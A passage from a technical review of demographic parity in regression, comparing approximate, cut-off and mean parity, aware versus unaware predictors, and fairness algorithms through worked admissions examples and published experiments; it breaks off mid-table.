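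Some methods penalize unfairness instead of limiting it. Minimizing the MSE plus $\lambda U(g)$ gives the same family of predictors, with $\alpha=1/(1+\lambda)^2$. A penalty weight of 1 leaves a quarter of the unfairness, a weight of 9 leaves 1%, and no finite weight reaches exact parity.

All of this assumes that the college knows $f^*$. If it averages a trained model $h$ with the fair version of $h$, the MSE changes by

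$$2(1-t)\,c+(1-t)^2\,U(h),$$

where $c$ is the average product of the model's error (prediction minus outcome) and the full adjustment. For $f^*$, $c$ is zero, which is why the first steps are nearly free. A model with positive $c$ loses accuracy in proportion to the adjustment from the very start, and a model with negative $c$ becomes more accurate at first.

### An absolute limit on the distance between groups

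A constraint relative to $U(f^*)$ still allows a large gap if the original gap was very large. Wang and colleagues instead set an absolute limit, $\epsilon$, on the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups. For example, the college could require a distance of at most 0.2 grade points. They cover W1, the average absolute gap between matching ranks, and W∞, the largest gap at any rank, as well as W2.

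With two groups and squared error, the solution leaves the weighted average at each rank alone, because changing it would add error without bringing the groups closer. That leaves only the gaps to choose. If the gap at rank $u$ goes from $\Delta^*(u)$ to $\Delta(u)$, the rise in MSE is

$$p(1-p)\int_0^1\big(\Delta^*(u)-\Delta(u)\big)^2du .$$

Each distance leads to its own rule for making this small. Under a W2 limit, the best predictor multiplies every gap by the same factor (shrinkage). Under a W1 limit, it subtracts the same amount from every gap and sets any gap smaller than that amount to zero (soft-thresholding). Under a W∞ limit, it cuts gaps larger than $\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon$ and leaves the others as they are (clipping). If the college halves each distance in turn, the gaps become:

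| Rank within group | Original gap | W2 halved | W1 halved | W∞ halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Highest | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Rise in MSE | | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Share of the full cost | | 25% | 22% | 15% |

Clipping raises error least here, mainly because it removes the least of the gap, leaving 66% of the original W2. At any given remaining W2, shrinkage raises error least. The choice of method affects where the remaining gap falls more than it affects error. Soft-thresholding leaves the two top applicants 0.4 apart, which is a poor result for a college that cares most about admission at the top, while clipping keeps the gap to 0.3 or less at every rank.

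Under the W2 rule, prediction error rises by $p(1-p)(W_2-\epsilon)^2$, so halving the distance adds a quarter as much error as full parity. This agrees with Chzhen and Schreuder's law, in which halving the distance corresponds to $\alpha=0.25$ because $\alpha$ is a ratio of squared distances.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on simulated data. Setting the W2 limit at half the original gap removed almost half of the gap in the test data and raised MSE by about a quarter as much as exact parity did. Each of the 50 simulations had 2,000 people in two equally common groups, with five correlated normal features per person. The outcome was a linear function of the features plus noise with variance 1. The intercept was 1 in one group and 3 in the other, and the slopes differed somewhat. They trained a random forest for each group on 40% of the data, learned the adjustment on another 30% and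 measured errors on the rest.

The theory predicts this well. The two groups' values of $f^*$ have means of 1 and 3 and nearly the same spread, so W2 is about 2.0, and the error should rise by 1.0 under full parity and by 0.25 when half the gap remains. A second simulation added 3 points to one group's outcomes for people with a high value of the first feature, which widened the gap at the top of the distribution. The same pattern held. In the example Wang and colleagues plot, clipping left about 62% of the ranks unchanged.

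They also simulated three groups, with 20%, 30% and 50% of the population and intercepts of 1, 3 and 5. The MSE was 1.14 with the loosest limit, 1.78 with a limit of half the largest original gap and 3.67 under exact parity. The half-gap limit therefore produced about 25% of the full rise of 2.53, which is close to the 2.44 expected from the variance of the intercepts. Approximate parity still changes a minority's predictions more. At the half-gap limit, the root mean square change was 1.58 for the smallest group and 0.54 for the largest.

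### Income predictions in California

Wang and colleagues then predicted the logarithm of personal income for 207,019 working adults in California, using the Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. Their gradient-boosting model used nine features, including age, education, occupation, weekly hours and sex. Race was not one of the features, but the fairness adjustment used it. They first compared White adults with everyone else.

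The unadjusted model explained 58.2% of the variance in log income in the test data. Full parity lowered this by 0.78 percentage points, a 1.9% rise in MSE, and removed more than 90% of the gap between the groups. Error rose little because the groups' predictions were already close. The original $W_2$ was 0.19 in log income, so $p(1-p)W_2^2$ could not exceed about 0.009.

A tolerance of 48% of the original gap avoided 61% of the accuracy loss for both W1 and W2, whereas the W2 formula predicts 73%. Much of the shortfall arises because the procedure replaces each prediction with a value looked up by estimated rank as soon as the limit requires any change. At a tolerance of 97%, where the formula implies almost no loss, a tenth of the full accuracy loss had already occurred. A 48% tolerance incurs about 31% of the remaining loss, compared with a predicted 27%.

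In a second analysis, with White, Black and Asian adults as separate groups, enforcing exact parity on the calibration data reduced the largest W2 gap in the test data from 0.279 to 0.082. Explained variance fell by 0.99 percentage points, and MSE rose by about 2.3%. The largest gap at every tolerance was between Black and Asian adults, so an audit that compared each minority only with the White majority, about three quarters of the sample, would have missed it. Both analyses used a single random split of the data, so small differences between tolerances could be due to chance.

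### Parity only at chosen cut-offs

Charpentier and colleagues propose requiring parity only at a few cut-offs $z_1,\dots,z_M$. A college with one admissions cut-off, for example, may not care about differences between groups elsewhere. They cite similar cases in law, where European and British pay rules call for employers to report medians and quartiles, and audits of US lenders compare approval rates. In one version of the proposal, the institution also fixes the share of each group that must fall at or below each cut-off, which is the same as fixing chosen quantiles. In another, each group's share only has to match the population's. A third version requires parity throughout a chosen range.

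Suppose the college wants equal admission rates at a cut-off of 3.1, where it currently admits two applicants from group A and none from group B. The solution that adds the least error lowers the prediction for the weaker of the two admitted A applicants from 3.2 to 3.1 and raises the top prediction in B from 3.0 to just above 3.1. Each group then has one admission. The MSE rises by 0.0025, about 6% of the increase under full parity. But 87% of W2 remains, the group averages are still 0.35 apart, and a cut-off of 2.9 would still admit two applicants from A for every one from B.

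The general solution works in the same way. For a person in group $s$, the optimal predictor chooses the value $y$ that minimizes

$$p_s\,(y-f^*)^2+\sum_m\lambda_{s,m}\,\mathbf 1\{y\le z_m\},$$

where $\lambda_{s,m}$ is a charge for a prediction at or below cut-off $z_m$. With a single cut-off and a positive charge, the predictor lifts everyone within $\sqrt{\lambda/p_s}$ below the cut-off to just above it. With a negative charge it lowers people who were just above. Everyone else keeps their original prediction, apart from rounding, since Charpentier and colleagues restrict predictions to a fine grid. Their algorithm sets the charges so that the shares come out right.

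This concentrates all the distortion near the cut-off. Two applicants from the same group with almost the same $f^*$ can get very different predictions if one falls just inside the band that the predictor raises and the other just outside. Charpentier and colleagues warn about these discontinuities, and they also warn that an institution could choose its cut-offs to hide disparities elsewhere. The second risk seems more serious, because changing the admissions cut-off after the model is built can bring those disparities back.

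The simulations used a decision tree as the base learner and 4,000 people in two groups whose outcomes differed in level and shape. Requiring parity at the three quartiles narrowed the gaps between the groups at those points but let them differ elsewhere. Requiring parity over a range left the tails comparatively unchanged. Matching the whole distribution made the groups' predictions overlap almost completely but could distort them substantially. As the number of cut-offs grew, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between the groups fell and the prediction error rose.

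They found the same ordering on the Communities and Crime data, which covers 1,994 US communities, using a gradient-boosting model (LightGBM) as the base learner. Enforcing parity only at selected cut-offs reduced the differences between groups near those cut-offs and typically raised error less than full parity did. But they measured error as the distance from the unconstrained model's predictions, so the results show how much the constraint changed the predictions, not how much worse the predictions fit recorded crime.

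### Why a KS tolerance has no simple price

Agarwal and colleagues build their fair-regression algorithm around a limit on the KS distance. With two groups, a limit of 0.05 means that selection rates may differ by at most five percentage points, so it seems harsh of Chzhen and Schreuder to call the size of such a tolerance unintuitive. They are right, however, that no formula like theirs gives the resulting increase in prediction error.

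One obstacle is that KS does not measure the size of the gaps that determine squared error. Take the earlier example, where everyone in A has a prediction of 3.00 and everyone in B has 3.01. If the groups are the same size, full parity raises mean squared error by 0.000025. If everyone in B had 4.00 instead, it would raise it by 0.25, but KS is 1 in both cases. For two normal distributions with the same spread, KS depends on the gap between the means divided by the spread, while the increase in error from full parity depends on the gap alone.

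A KS tolerance also ties together different ranks. The condition $F_B(t)-F_A(t)\le\epsilon$ for every $t$ is equivalent to

$$Q_A(u-\epsilon)\le Q_B(u)\quad\text{for every } u>\epsilon .$$

With a tolerance of 0.25, for example, the third-ranked applicant in A must not have a higher prediction than the top applicant in B. The formulas for $U$ and W2 compare only people at the same rank, so the college can decide the direction of each adjustment one rank at a time. It can't do this under a KS tolerance, because a change at one rank affects which predictions are allowed at another.

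The college example shows how much the two kinds of limit can differ. As the W2 rule shrinks every gap, KS stays at 0.5 until each gap is 40% smaller, then drops to 0.25 and stays there until the gaps are exactly zero. Reaching a KS of 0.25 this way raises the MSE by 0.0072. The smallest increase that achieves the same KS is 0.0025, which comes from predicting 3.1 for both the third-ranked applicant in A and the top applicant in B.

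A small $U$ also limits KS only loosely. Chzhen and Schreuder's bound on the sum of the groups' KS distances from the whole population is proportional to the fourth root of $U$. If the constant stays the same, halving the bound requires cutting $U$ to a sixteenth of its value, which raises prediction error by 56% as much as full parity does.

### Equal averages and DPVar

Mean parity raises prediction error less than full parity does, because it leaves the groups' differences in spread and shape in place. For the college, this avoids only 0.005 of the 0.045 increase in error. In the earlier example, where predictions are distributed as $N(0.4,0.1^2)$ for the minority and $N(0.6,0.2^2)$ for the majority, it avoids a fifth of the increase. Both groups then average 0.55, but a cut-off of 0.75 still selects 16% of the majority and only 2% of the minority.

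Chzhen and Schreuder compared the two requirements on the crime data. One of their methods fits a linear model and shifts only the groups' average predictions. It did reasonably well, and at moderately low values of $\alpha$ it beat a nearest-neighbour model adjusted to match the full distributions. But it could not reach very low unfairness, and a random forest with full matching had a better trade-off throughout.

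Petrulionyte and colleagues extend approximate mean parity to attributes that are continuous and have several dimensions, such as the demographic make-up of a town. They measure disparity by DPVar, the variance of the average prediction across values of the attribute $A$:

$$\mathrm{DPVar}(f)=\mathrm{Var}_A\big(\mathbb E[f(X)\mid A]\big).$$

With two groups, this is $p(1-p)$ times the squared gap in average predictions. When $A$ is continuous, almost no two towns share the same value, so the average prediction at each value has to be estimated, and it changes whenever the model changes.

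Their solution trains two neural networks together. The first predicts the outcome from $X$, and the second learns to predict the first network's outputs from $A$, which estimates the average prediction for each demographic profile. Training lowers the first network's predictions for profiles whose average is above the overall mean and raises them for profiles below it, while also reducing the squared error. Petrulionyte and colleagues compute this update in two ways. Functional bilevel optimization (FBO) uses an exact formula for the gradient and plugs in the second network's estimates. Iterative differentiation (ITD) follows the second network through several training steps to see how its estimates respond to changes in the first.

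A controlled experiment by Petrulionyte and colleagues shows that mean parity can raise error much less than full parity. The outcome depends on two features. The mean of the first feature changes with $A$, but for the second feature only the variance does. Their formulas imply that the best linear predictor has an MSE of 0.03 without a constraint and 1.01 under mean parity, which rules out the first feature. Full parity would also rule out the second and raise the MSE to 6.01. They designed the example to separate the two requirements, so these differences shouldn't be taken as typical. FBO came close to the best attainable trade-off between error and mean parity over almost the whole range, and ITD covered a shorter part of it.

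The trade-off in this experiment also resembles Chzhen and Schreuder's. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the best linear predictor has a DPVar of $1/(1.0225+\lambda)^2$, where the 0.0225 comes from noise in the first feature. Without that noise, DPVar would fall to $1/(1+\lambda)^2$ of its original value, exactly as $U$ does.

Petrulionyte and colleagues next compared six methods on 21 data sets selected from 105 public regression tasks. They created semi-synthetic sensitive attributes by removing between 3 and 20 real numerical columns from each data set's inputs and treating those columns as sensitive. For each data set, they set a tight, a middle and a loose limit on DPVar, and recorded which method had the lowest test MSE among those that met the limit in validation. ITD had the lowest test MSE most often at all three limits. FBO came second at the tight and loose limits, and narrowly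 third at the middle one.

Win rates don't measure how much error rose. The benchmark also could not show how much mean parity typically raises error, because its selection rules excluded every task where removing the part of the predictions that depends on $A$ raised the MSE by less than 2% of the outcome's variance.

A test with real demographic attributes used the crime data with ten of them: four percentages for race and ethnicity, four for age, the percentage of residents born abroad and the percentage who spoke limited English. The models predicted violent crime from 72 other features. FBO, ITD and a much simpler method had the lowest errors over most of the range of DPVar. The simpler method is a linear model with a penalty on the covariance between its predictions and the attributes. Another method penalized how well a linear regression could recover the predictions from the attributes.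 It reached the lowest DPVar but lost much more accuracy. When the limits were loose, all the methods had similar errors.

On these data, the two neural methods had no clear advantage over a linear model that takes a single calculation to fit. However, the comparison put them at a disadvantage, because they learned to predict crime from 600 communities, while the linear model used 1,200. None of these methods controls the spread or tails of the predictions, so two kinds of town with the same average prediction could still differ widely in how often the model predicts high crime.

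## What changes when the model may not use the protected attribute

The optimal fair predictor ranks each applicant within their own group, so the college has to know the group of everyone it scores. It often lacks that information or is not allowed to use it. Zhao points to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which generally bars automated decisions based on data such as race or religious belief. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, use a distinction from employment discrimination law. A model has "treatment disparity" if it formally treats members of different groups differently, and "impact disparity" if its results differ between groups, even unintentionally. An aware predictor, which takes the protected attribute as an input, removes impact disparity through treatment disparity. An unaware predictor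 takes only the applicant's file as input, although its developers may still use group labels in the training data.

The other features in a person's file usually reveal a good deal about their group, so developers still have to impose parity, now with a model that uses those features alone. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) notes that a model trained on ZIP codes, surnames or occupations may itself be challenged as disparate treatment. Combinations of features can be just as revealing, such as a person's browsing history, which can disclose gender (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025).

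### A lower bound on the two groups' errors

Write $E_s(g)$ for the root mean squared error of predictor $g$ in group $s$, and $Y_s$ for the distribution of recorded outcomes in that group. Zhao proves that if $g$ satisfies parity, then

$$E_A(g)+E_B(g)\ \ge\ W_2(Y_A,Y_B).$$

The proof treats W2 as a distance and travels from one group's outcomes to the other's by way of the predictions. With $g_s$ for the distribution of predictions in group $s$, the triangle inequality gives

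$$W_2(Y_A,Y_B)\le W_2(Y_A,g_A)+W_2(g_A,g_B)+W_2(g_B,Y_B).$$

Parity makes the middle term zero. Each outer term is at most the group's root mean squared error, because W2 is the smallest root mean squared difference over all pairings of outcomes with predictions, and pairing each person's outcome with their own prediction is one of them.

Zhao's Gaussian example attains the bound. The features $x$ follow the same standard normal distribution in both groups, and the outcome is $w\cdot x-1$ in one group and $w\cdot x+1$ in the other, where $w$ has length 1. The outcomes then follow $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$, which are a distance of 2 apart. The predictor $w\cdot x$ satisfies parity and is off by exactly 1 for everyone, so the two groups' errors also sum to 2.

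In a weighted version of the bound, the root mean squared error over the whole population is at least $q\,W_2(Y_A,Y_B)$, where $q$ is the smaller group's share. For a minority of 10% and a distance of 0.42, this bound is only 0.042, but a model that predicts the majority perfectly must have an error of at least 0.42 in the minority. Zhao therefore recommends the balanced error rate, the plain average of the two groups' errors, and later used it to train networks on law-school records.

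When there is no noise, the barycenter theorem gives a higher minimum for squared error than Zhao's weighted bound. The theorem's minimum for overall MSE is $q(1-q)W_2^2$, while squaring Zhao's bound gives $q^2W_2^2$, a ninth as much for a 10% minority. The higher minimum also applies to unaware predictors, because a predictor that uses only the file is a special case of one that may use the file and the group. Zhao's result is more useful for other measures of error. For mean absolute error, the weighted bound is $q$ times the average absolute gap between matching ranks, which is exactly the error an aware predictor adds by moving only the minority's predictions.

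Most of this analysis assumes no noise, meaning that the file and the group together determine the outcome. The bound on the sum still holds with noise, but it can become useless because it is a lower bound on total error, and noise alone may produce that much error. Suppose the college's unconstrained model has an MSE of 0.20 in each group. The square roots of these errors sum to 0.89, while the groups' grade distributions are at most 0.42 apart if the noise is alike in both groups. The bound therefore doesn't rule out parity with no increase in error, although by the barycenter theorem parity would raise the same college's MSE by 0.045.

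Zhao also gives a version of the bound for noisy outcomes and approximate parity. A group's excess error is the amount by which its root error exceeds the lowest attainable one. The sum of the groups' excess errors is at least the distance between their best unconstrained predictions, minus twice the sum of their lowest attainable root errors, minus the permitted gap. For the college under exact parity, this lower bound is 0.42 − 1.79, which is uninformative because it is negative and excess errors cannot be.

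### Is parity cheaper for an unaware model?

Zhao claims, and repeats in the 2023 published version, that without noise, parity reduces accuracy less for an unaware predictor than for an aware one. The reasoning is that the aware model starts out more accurate, but under parity both kinds of model are limited to the same set of predictors, so the aware model loses more accuracy.

An aware model, which may use the protected attribute, can choose any fair predictor available to an unaware model, and many others. The best fair aware predictor therefore never has a larger error than the best fair unaware one, and often has a smaller one. Zhao's proof shows that a lower bound on the unaware predictor's error is below the exact cost for an aware predictor. It doesn't show that the unaware predictor does as well, because its actual error may be well above that bound.

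The earlier two-school example, with groups of the same size, shows both possibilities. In the first case, the file determines grades exactly. Grades range from 3.0 to 3.4 at the first school, which 80% of A and 30% of B attend, and from 2.4 to 2.8 at the second. In the second case, everyone in A earns half a point more than in the first case, and everyone in B earns half a point less.

| Gap between A and B with the same file | Predictor | MSE without parity | MSE with parity | Rise |
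|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Aware | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| None | Unaware | 0 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 1 point | Aware | 0 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| 1 point | Unaware | 0.187 | 0.489 | 0.302 |

With no gap, the group adds no information to the file, so both models start from zero error, and parity raises the unaware model's error three times as much. This contradicts Zhao's claim. With a gap of one point, the unaware model has the smaller rise, as Zhao predicts, because its error was already 0.187 higher without the group. Its final error is still larger. Adding the same random noise to everyone's grades would raise all eight MSEs equally and leave the rises unchanged.

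In the Gaussian example, which is the extreme case, an unaware predictor satisfies parity automatically because the features have the same distribution in both groups. If the groups are the same size, its MSE is 1 with or without the constraint, while the aware model's MSE rises from 0 to 1 when the constraint is imposed. An institution choosing between the two kinds of model should compare their errors under the parity constraint. The rise over a model's own baseline only measures how much error the constraint adds after that choice.

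### The best fair predictor without the attribute

In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher showed that the optimal unaware predictor needs only two numbers from each file. One is $f^*(x)$, the expected outcome given the file alone. The other measures how strongly the file points to one group:

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\mathbb P(S=A\mid X=x)}{p_A}-\frac{\mathbb P(S=B\mid X=x)}{p_B}.$$

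This score is positive for files more common in A, negative for files more common in B, and zero for files equally common in both. In the two-school example, it is 0.91 at the first school and −1.11 at the second.

As in Chzhen and Schreuder's unaware method, files with a score of zero keep their old predictions, and only the two groups' surpluses have to be matched. The optimal predictor pairs files from A's surplus with files from B's and gives each pair a common value. If the paired files have expected outcomes $h_1$ and $h_2$ and scores $d_1$ and $d_2$, that value is

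$$\frac{|d_2|\,h_1+|d_1|\,h_2}{|d_1|+|d_2|}.$$

When the model may not use the protected attribute, it adjusts predictions more for people whose other features strongly indicate their group. When those features indicate group only weakly, one group's surplus is small relative to the number of people who share them, so changing their prediction adds more error for the same gain in parity.

In the example, predictions fall by 0.27 at the first school and rise by 0.33 at the second, so they now range from 2.73 to 3.13 at both. This raises the MSE by 0.0891. Chzhen and Schreuder's method, which moves predictions at both schools by 0.30, raises it by 0.0900, so making the changes equal in size for both groups adds only 0.0009 here.

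Finding the best pairs is harder than in the aware case. An aware predictor's score depends only on the group, so matching equal ranks is enough and the barycenter formula follows. When the score varies from file to file, the pairing must depend on both numbers. This is an optimal transport problem, which involves moving one distribution onto another while minimizing a given objective, and it generally has no closed-form solution.

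The optimal unaware predictor also changes how students within each group rank by expected grade, which an aware predictor never needs to do. A student from the first school with an expected grade of 3.0 gets a prediction of 2.73, while one from the second school with an expected grade of 2.8 gets 3.13, even if both belong to group B.

### Small differences between groups, and approximate parity

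Exact parity can raise an unaware model's error substantially even when the groups are nearly identical. If 51% of A and 50% of B attended the first school, an aware predictor can achieve parity with a rise in error of about 0.0001. An unaware predictor has to give both schools the same distribution of predictions, because any difference between the schools would leave a small difference between the groups. This raises its error by 0.090, about as much as when the shares were 80% and 30%. If the shares were exactly equal, the error would not rise at all.

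The unadjusted model in this case has a KS distance of only 0.01, so a college that accepts a difference of one percentage point in selection rates can use it as is. Allowing approximate parity therefore matters more for unaware models than for aware ones, because the error that parity adds to an aware model shrinks along with the difference between the groups.

Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, worked out the optimal unaware predictor for two groups under approximate parity. They minimize the average squared change in predictions plus $\lambda$ times an unfairness penalty. One version of the penalty is the squared W2 distance between the two surpluses' predictions, multiplied by the size of the surpluses. It is never smaller than the squared W2 distance between the groups themselves. For a pair of files, the prediction $h_1$ becomes

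$$h_1+\frac{\lambda|d_1|}{1+\lambda(|d_1|+|d_2|)}\,(h_2-h_1).$$

With $\lambda=1$, this closes 67% of the gap between the two schools when attendance is 80% and 30%, but only 4% when it is 51% and 50%. More of the gap closes for pairs with strong scores than for pairs with weak ones, and the best pairing can change with $\lambda$. So averaging the unconstrained and fully fair predictions, a shortcut that works for models that may use the protected attribute, is generally not optimal for models that may not.

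The other version of the penalty uses total variation, which measures how much of the two distributions fails to overlap, regardless of how close the non-overlapping predictions are. The resulting predictor either gives both members of a pair the same value or leaves both predictions unchanged, so the people with the largest gaps keep them in full. Generali Lince and colleagues connect this to a sufficientarian view of fairness, which aims to secure enough equality for most people, and the W2 penalty to an egalitarian one. In their experiments on real data, the W2 penalty gave the better trade-off, even when they measured unfairness by total variation.

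They also ran simulations in which they varied how strongly one of two features depended on the group. When the dependence was very weak, their algorithm under exact parity predicted nearly the same value for everyone and had a high error. The school example explains much of this loss, but not all of it. The second feature never depended on the group, so predicting from it alone would have met parity with less error than predicting a constant. The rest of the loss probably comes from errors in the estimated group probabilities.

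### Why guessing the group does not work

Predicting each person's group from the other features and then applying the aware formula can fail to give demographic parity, as Generali Lince and colleagues show with a simple example. The outcome equals a single feature, which is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0.5 to 1 in group B, and the groups are the same size. Anyone below 0.5 must belong to A, and anyone above it is more likely to belong to B, so this method treats the upper half of A as members of B. With a cut-off of 0.625 on the resulting predictions, it selects 50% of B and 25% of A, whereas the aware formula applied to the true groups would select 50% of each.

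The shortcut also did badly on real records. It left 23% to 27% of the original W2 distance on US crime data and 37% to 46% on law-school data. On the Adult census data, one version left 85%, and another, which averaged the two groups' formulas by probability, increased the distance by 10%.

### Measured costs with and without the attribute

Generali Lince and colleagues compared aware and unaware versions of their algorithm under exact parity, using linear regression as the base learner and ten random splits of each data set. In the Adult data (48,842 US census records), the models predicted age, and gender was the protected attribute. The law-school data give first-year grades for 20,649 students, grouped as White or non-White. In the crime data, the groups were communities with and without a White majority.

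| Records | Rise in MSE, unaware | Rise in MSE, aware | W2 left, unaware | W2 left, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6% | 1% | 7% | 6% |
| Law school | 5% | 3% | 11% | 11% |
| Communities and Crime | 90% | 64% | 9% | 13% |

The unaware version had the larger error every time. The law-school difference is no bigger than the variation between splits, so it is weak evidence on its own. The difference is much larger on the crime data, but the unaware version also came closer to parity there, which may account for part of its extra error. All the percentages are relative to the same unconstrained model, so they compare final errors and do not test Zhao's claim, which would require a separate baseline for the aware model.

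A further test on the crime data used other base learners. With a random forest, the MSE under parity was 0.045 for the unaware version and 0.037 for the aware one. With gradient boosting, it was 0.041 and 0.037. With linear regression, the unaware version had the lower MSE, at 0.045 against 0.050. This more likely reflects a poor estimate of the aware version's adjustment than a real advantage for the unaware model. The best aware predictor cannot be worse than the best unaware one, and the 64% rise in the main comparison implies an aware MSE of about 0.036. The aware version also left twice as much of the W2 distance in this run.

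*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) presents an earlier unaware method that also relies on an estimated group probability, but restricts predictions to a grid and chooses among the grid points at random. In the paper's own tests on law-school and crime records, it matched or beat the method of Agarwal and colleagues. In the comparison by Generali Lince and colleagues, it raised the MSE by 6% on both the Adult and law-school data and by 100% on the crime data, and left 17% to 41% of the W2 distance. The loss from going without the attribute therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

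### Treating people by proxy

Lipton and colleagues object to using the protected attribute in training but withholding it at prediction time. They studied classifiers and argued that models trained this way indirectly reintroduce treatment disparity when other features correlate with the attribute. They also found that these models discriminate within groups and generally have a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than models that use the attribute openly.

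*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives an example using records of graduate admissions to a computer science programme. A model that could not use gender reached parity by favouring applicants in subfields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in subfields such as machine learning. This put women applying in machine learning at a disadvantage, even though the parity rule was meant to help women.

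The optimal unaware predictor makes the objection harder to dismiss, because one of its two inputs is a score for the applicant's probable group. According to Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, the law has no clear test for variables that stand in for race. Fagan proposes comparing the available decision tools and accepting the one with the weakest total proxy power. A model with an explicit group score would probably do badly on that test.

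Defenders of proxies reply that models often learn protected attributes indirectly, even when no one intends it. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) therefore argues that careful use of proxies can reduce harm, provided that institutions use them only to assess and promote fairness and consult those affected. The two-school example partly supports this reply. The unconstrained model already gives group B lower predictions through the school, so predictions would still differ by group even without a group score.

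Removing the proxy would not protect the students who lose from parity, either. If the college deleted the school from every file and kept only each student's position within their school, its best model would make the same predictions as the optimal unaware predictor, and the 30% of group B who attended the first school would still lose 0.27 points. They would avoid this loss under an aware predictor. A college that may not use one can still reduce the loss to 0.18 points by accepting approximate parity at $\lambda=1$.

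## How algorithms impose parity, and the error that estimation adds

The smallest possible rise in error is calculated as if the college knew the regression function and each group's exact distribution of predictions. In practice, the college has to estimate both from records, and the estimates add more error. How much they add depends partly on the algorithm. Most algorithms belong to one of three families. Penalties change what the model minimizes during training, reductions retrain an ordinary learner many times on altered data, and post-processing keeps the trained model and changes only its outputs.

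### Penalties

A penalty method minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-g)^2+\lambda\,D(g),$$

where $D$ is some measure of disparity between the groups. At $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary regression, and a larger $\lambda$ gives up more accuracy for less disparity.

If the penalty is the unfairness $U$ and the model can take any form, the solutions are the weighted averages of $f^*$ and the optimal fair predictor from the discussion of approximate parity. For example, a penalty weight of 1 moves the prediction for the top applicant in group A from 3.6 to 3.45, halfway to the fair prediction of 3.3. A trained model has less freedom. A linear model uses the same coefficients for everyone, so it can only make adjustments that those coefficients can express.

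The KS distance is a poor penalty because it changes in jumps. A tiny change in the coefficients usually moves nobody across a cut-off, so the training algorithm gets no signal about which direction reduces the gap. Many methods therefore use a smoother measure. Agarwal and colleagues describe several earlier algorithms for linear regression that only remove the correlation between the prediction and the protected attribute, or control a few similar quantities. With two groups, zero correlation is the same as mean parity.

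Penalties work whether or not the model may use the protected attribute. But the analyst usually can't tell in advance how much disparity a given $\lambda$ will leave, and has to train the model at several values and measure the results on held-out records. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026), by Feng, Wang and colleagues, also points out that a parity condition on the training data typically makes the optimization non-convex. Training can then stop at a solution that is not the best one.

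### Reduction to weighted learning problems

Agarwal and colleagues limit the KS distance directly. They rescale outcomes and predictions to run from 0 to 1, then round each prediction down to a grid, which in their experiments has 40 steps of 0.025. They then need to enforce parity only at 40 cut-offs instead of at every cut-off. They prove that rounding raises the lowest attainable loss by at most one grid step. For squared error this bound is very loose. It allows MSE to rise by 0.05, but moving the regression function's predictions by less than 0.025 can add at most about 0.0006.

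The next step turns the regression into a series of yes-or-no questions: is the prediction at least $z$? A prediction of 0.6 amounts to answering yes at every cut-off up to 0.6 and no above it. With half the squared error as the loss, the charge for answering yes at $z$ is simply

$$c(y,z)=z-y .$$

If someone's recorded outcome is 0.6, a yes at 0.4 has a penalty of −0.2 and a yes at 0.8 has a penalty of 0.2. Averaging these penalties over the grid gives the original loss, apart from a constant that does not depend on the prediction. A learner whose answers have a low average penalty therefore also predicts well.

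The algorithm enforces parity by adding penalties to the loss. At each cut-off, the share of yes answers in a group may differ from the share in the whole population by at most $\varepsilon$. If group A has too many at 0.8, the algorithm adds a penalty for each yes there for a member of A. With two groups of equal size, each yes for a member of B then reduces the loss by the same amount. Suppose the amount is 0.05. For a member of A with an outcome of 0.84, a yes at 0.8 used to reduce the loss by 0.04 and now increases it by 0.01. For a member of B with an outcome of 0.76, a yes used to increase the loss by 0.04 and now reduces it by 0.01. When the learner retrains on the adjusted loss, it lowers some predictions in A below 0.8 and raises some in B above it.

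The algorithm alternates between retraining the model and updating the charges, which grow fastest where the violation is largest. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a two-player game in which one player chooses models to reduce the total charge and the other sets the charges to penalize violations. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice.

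For each applicant, it picks one of the models trained along the way at random and uses that model's prediction, so two applicants with identical files can get different predictions. Averaging the models' predictions would remove this randomness and lower the MSE, but it can break parity. Suppose two models both predict 0.2 for half of each group and 0.8 for the other half, with the same halves in A but opposite halves in B. Each model satisfies parity, and so does picking between them at random. Averaging them gives everyone in B 0.5 and leaves A at 0.2 and 0.8.

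The exact version is also slow because it needs a copy of every record for each cut-off. Training on half of the 1,994 communities in the crime data therefore means fitting a classifier to about 40,000 rows in every round. A faster version gives each record a single new target, the value that minimizes its total charge, and fits an ordinary least-squares model to those targets. Agarwal and colleagues call this a heuristic, and their guarantee assumes that the learner solves each round's problem properly. Under that assumption, the excess loss shrinks at best in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ training records, and a group's excess violation shrinks at best in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_s}$ for the $n_s$ records from that group.

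Feng and colleagues criticize the method because its grid adds approximation error and requires extra tuning. With 40 steps, the approximation error is negligible for squared loss. The repeated retraining and the lottery seem to be more serious drawbacks. In return, the college gets a limit stated in selection rates and can use the method without knowing which groups people belong to when it scores them.

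### Post-processing by rank

The post-processing algorithm of Chzhen and colleagues takes the formula for the optimal fair predictor and replaces each unknown with an estimate. The college trains any model on records with known grades, then runs files from each group through it. These files need no recorded grades, because the college uses them only to learn how the model's predictions are distributed. They can include applicants who never enrolled, as long as those applicants resemble the people the college will score.

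Suppose that group A is 60% of the population and group B is 40%, and that the college has five predictions from each:

| Rank within group | Group A | Group B | Fair prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.84 |
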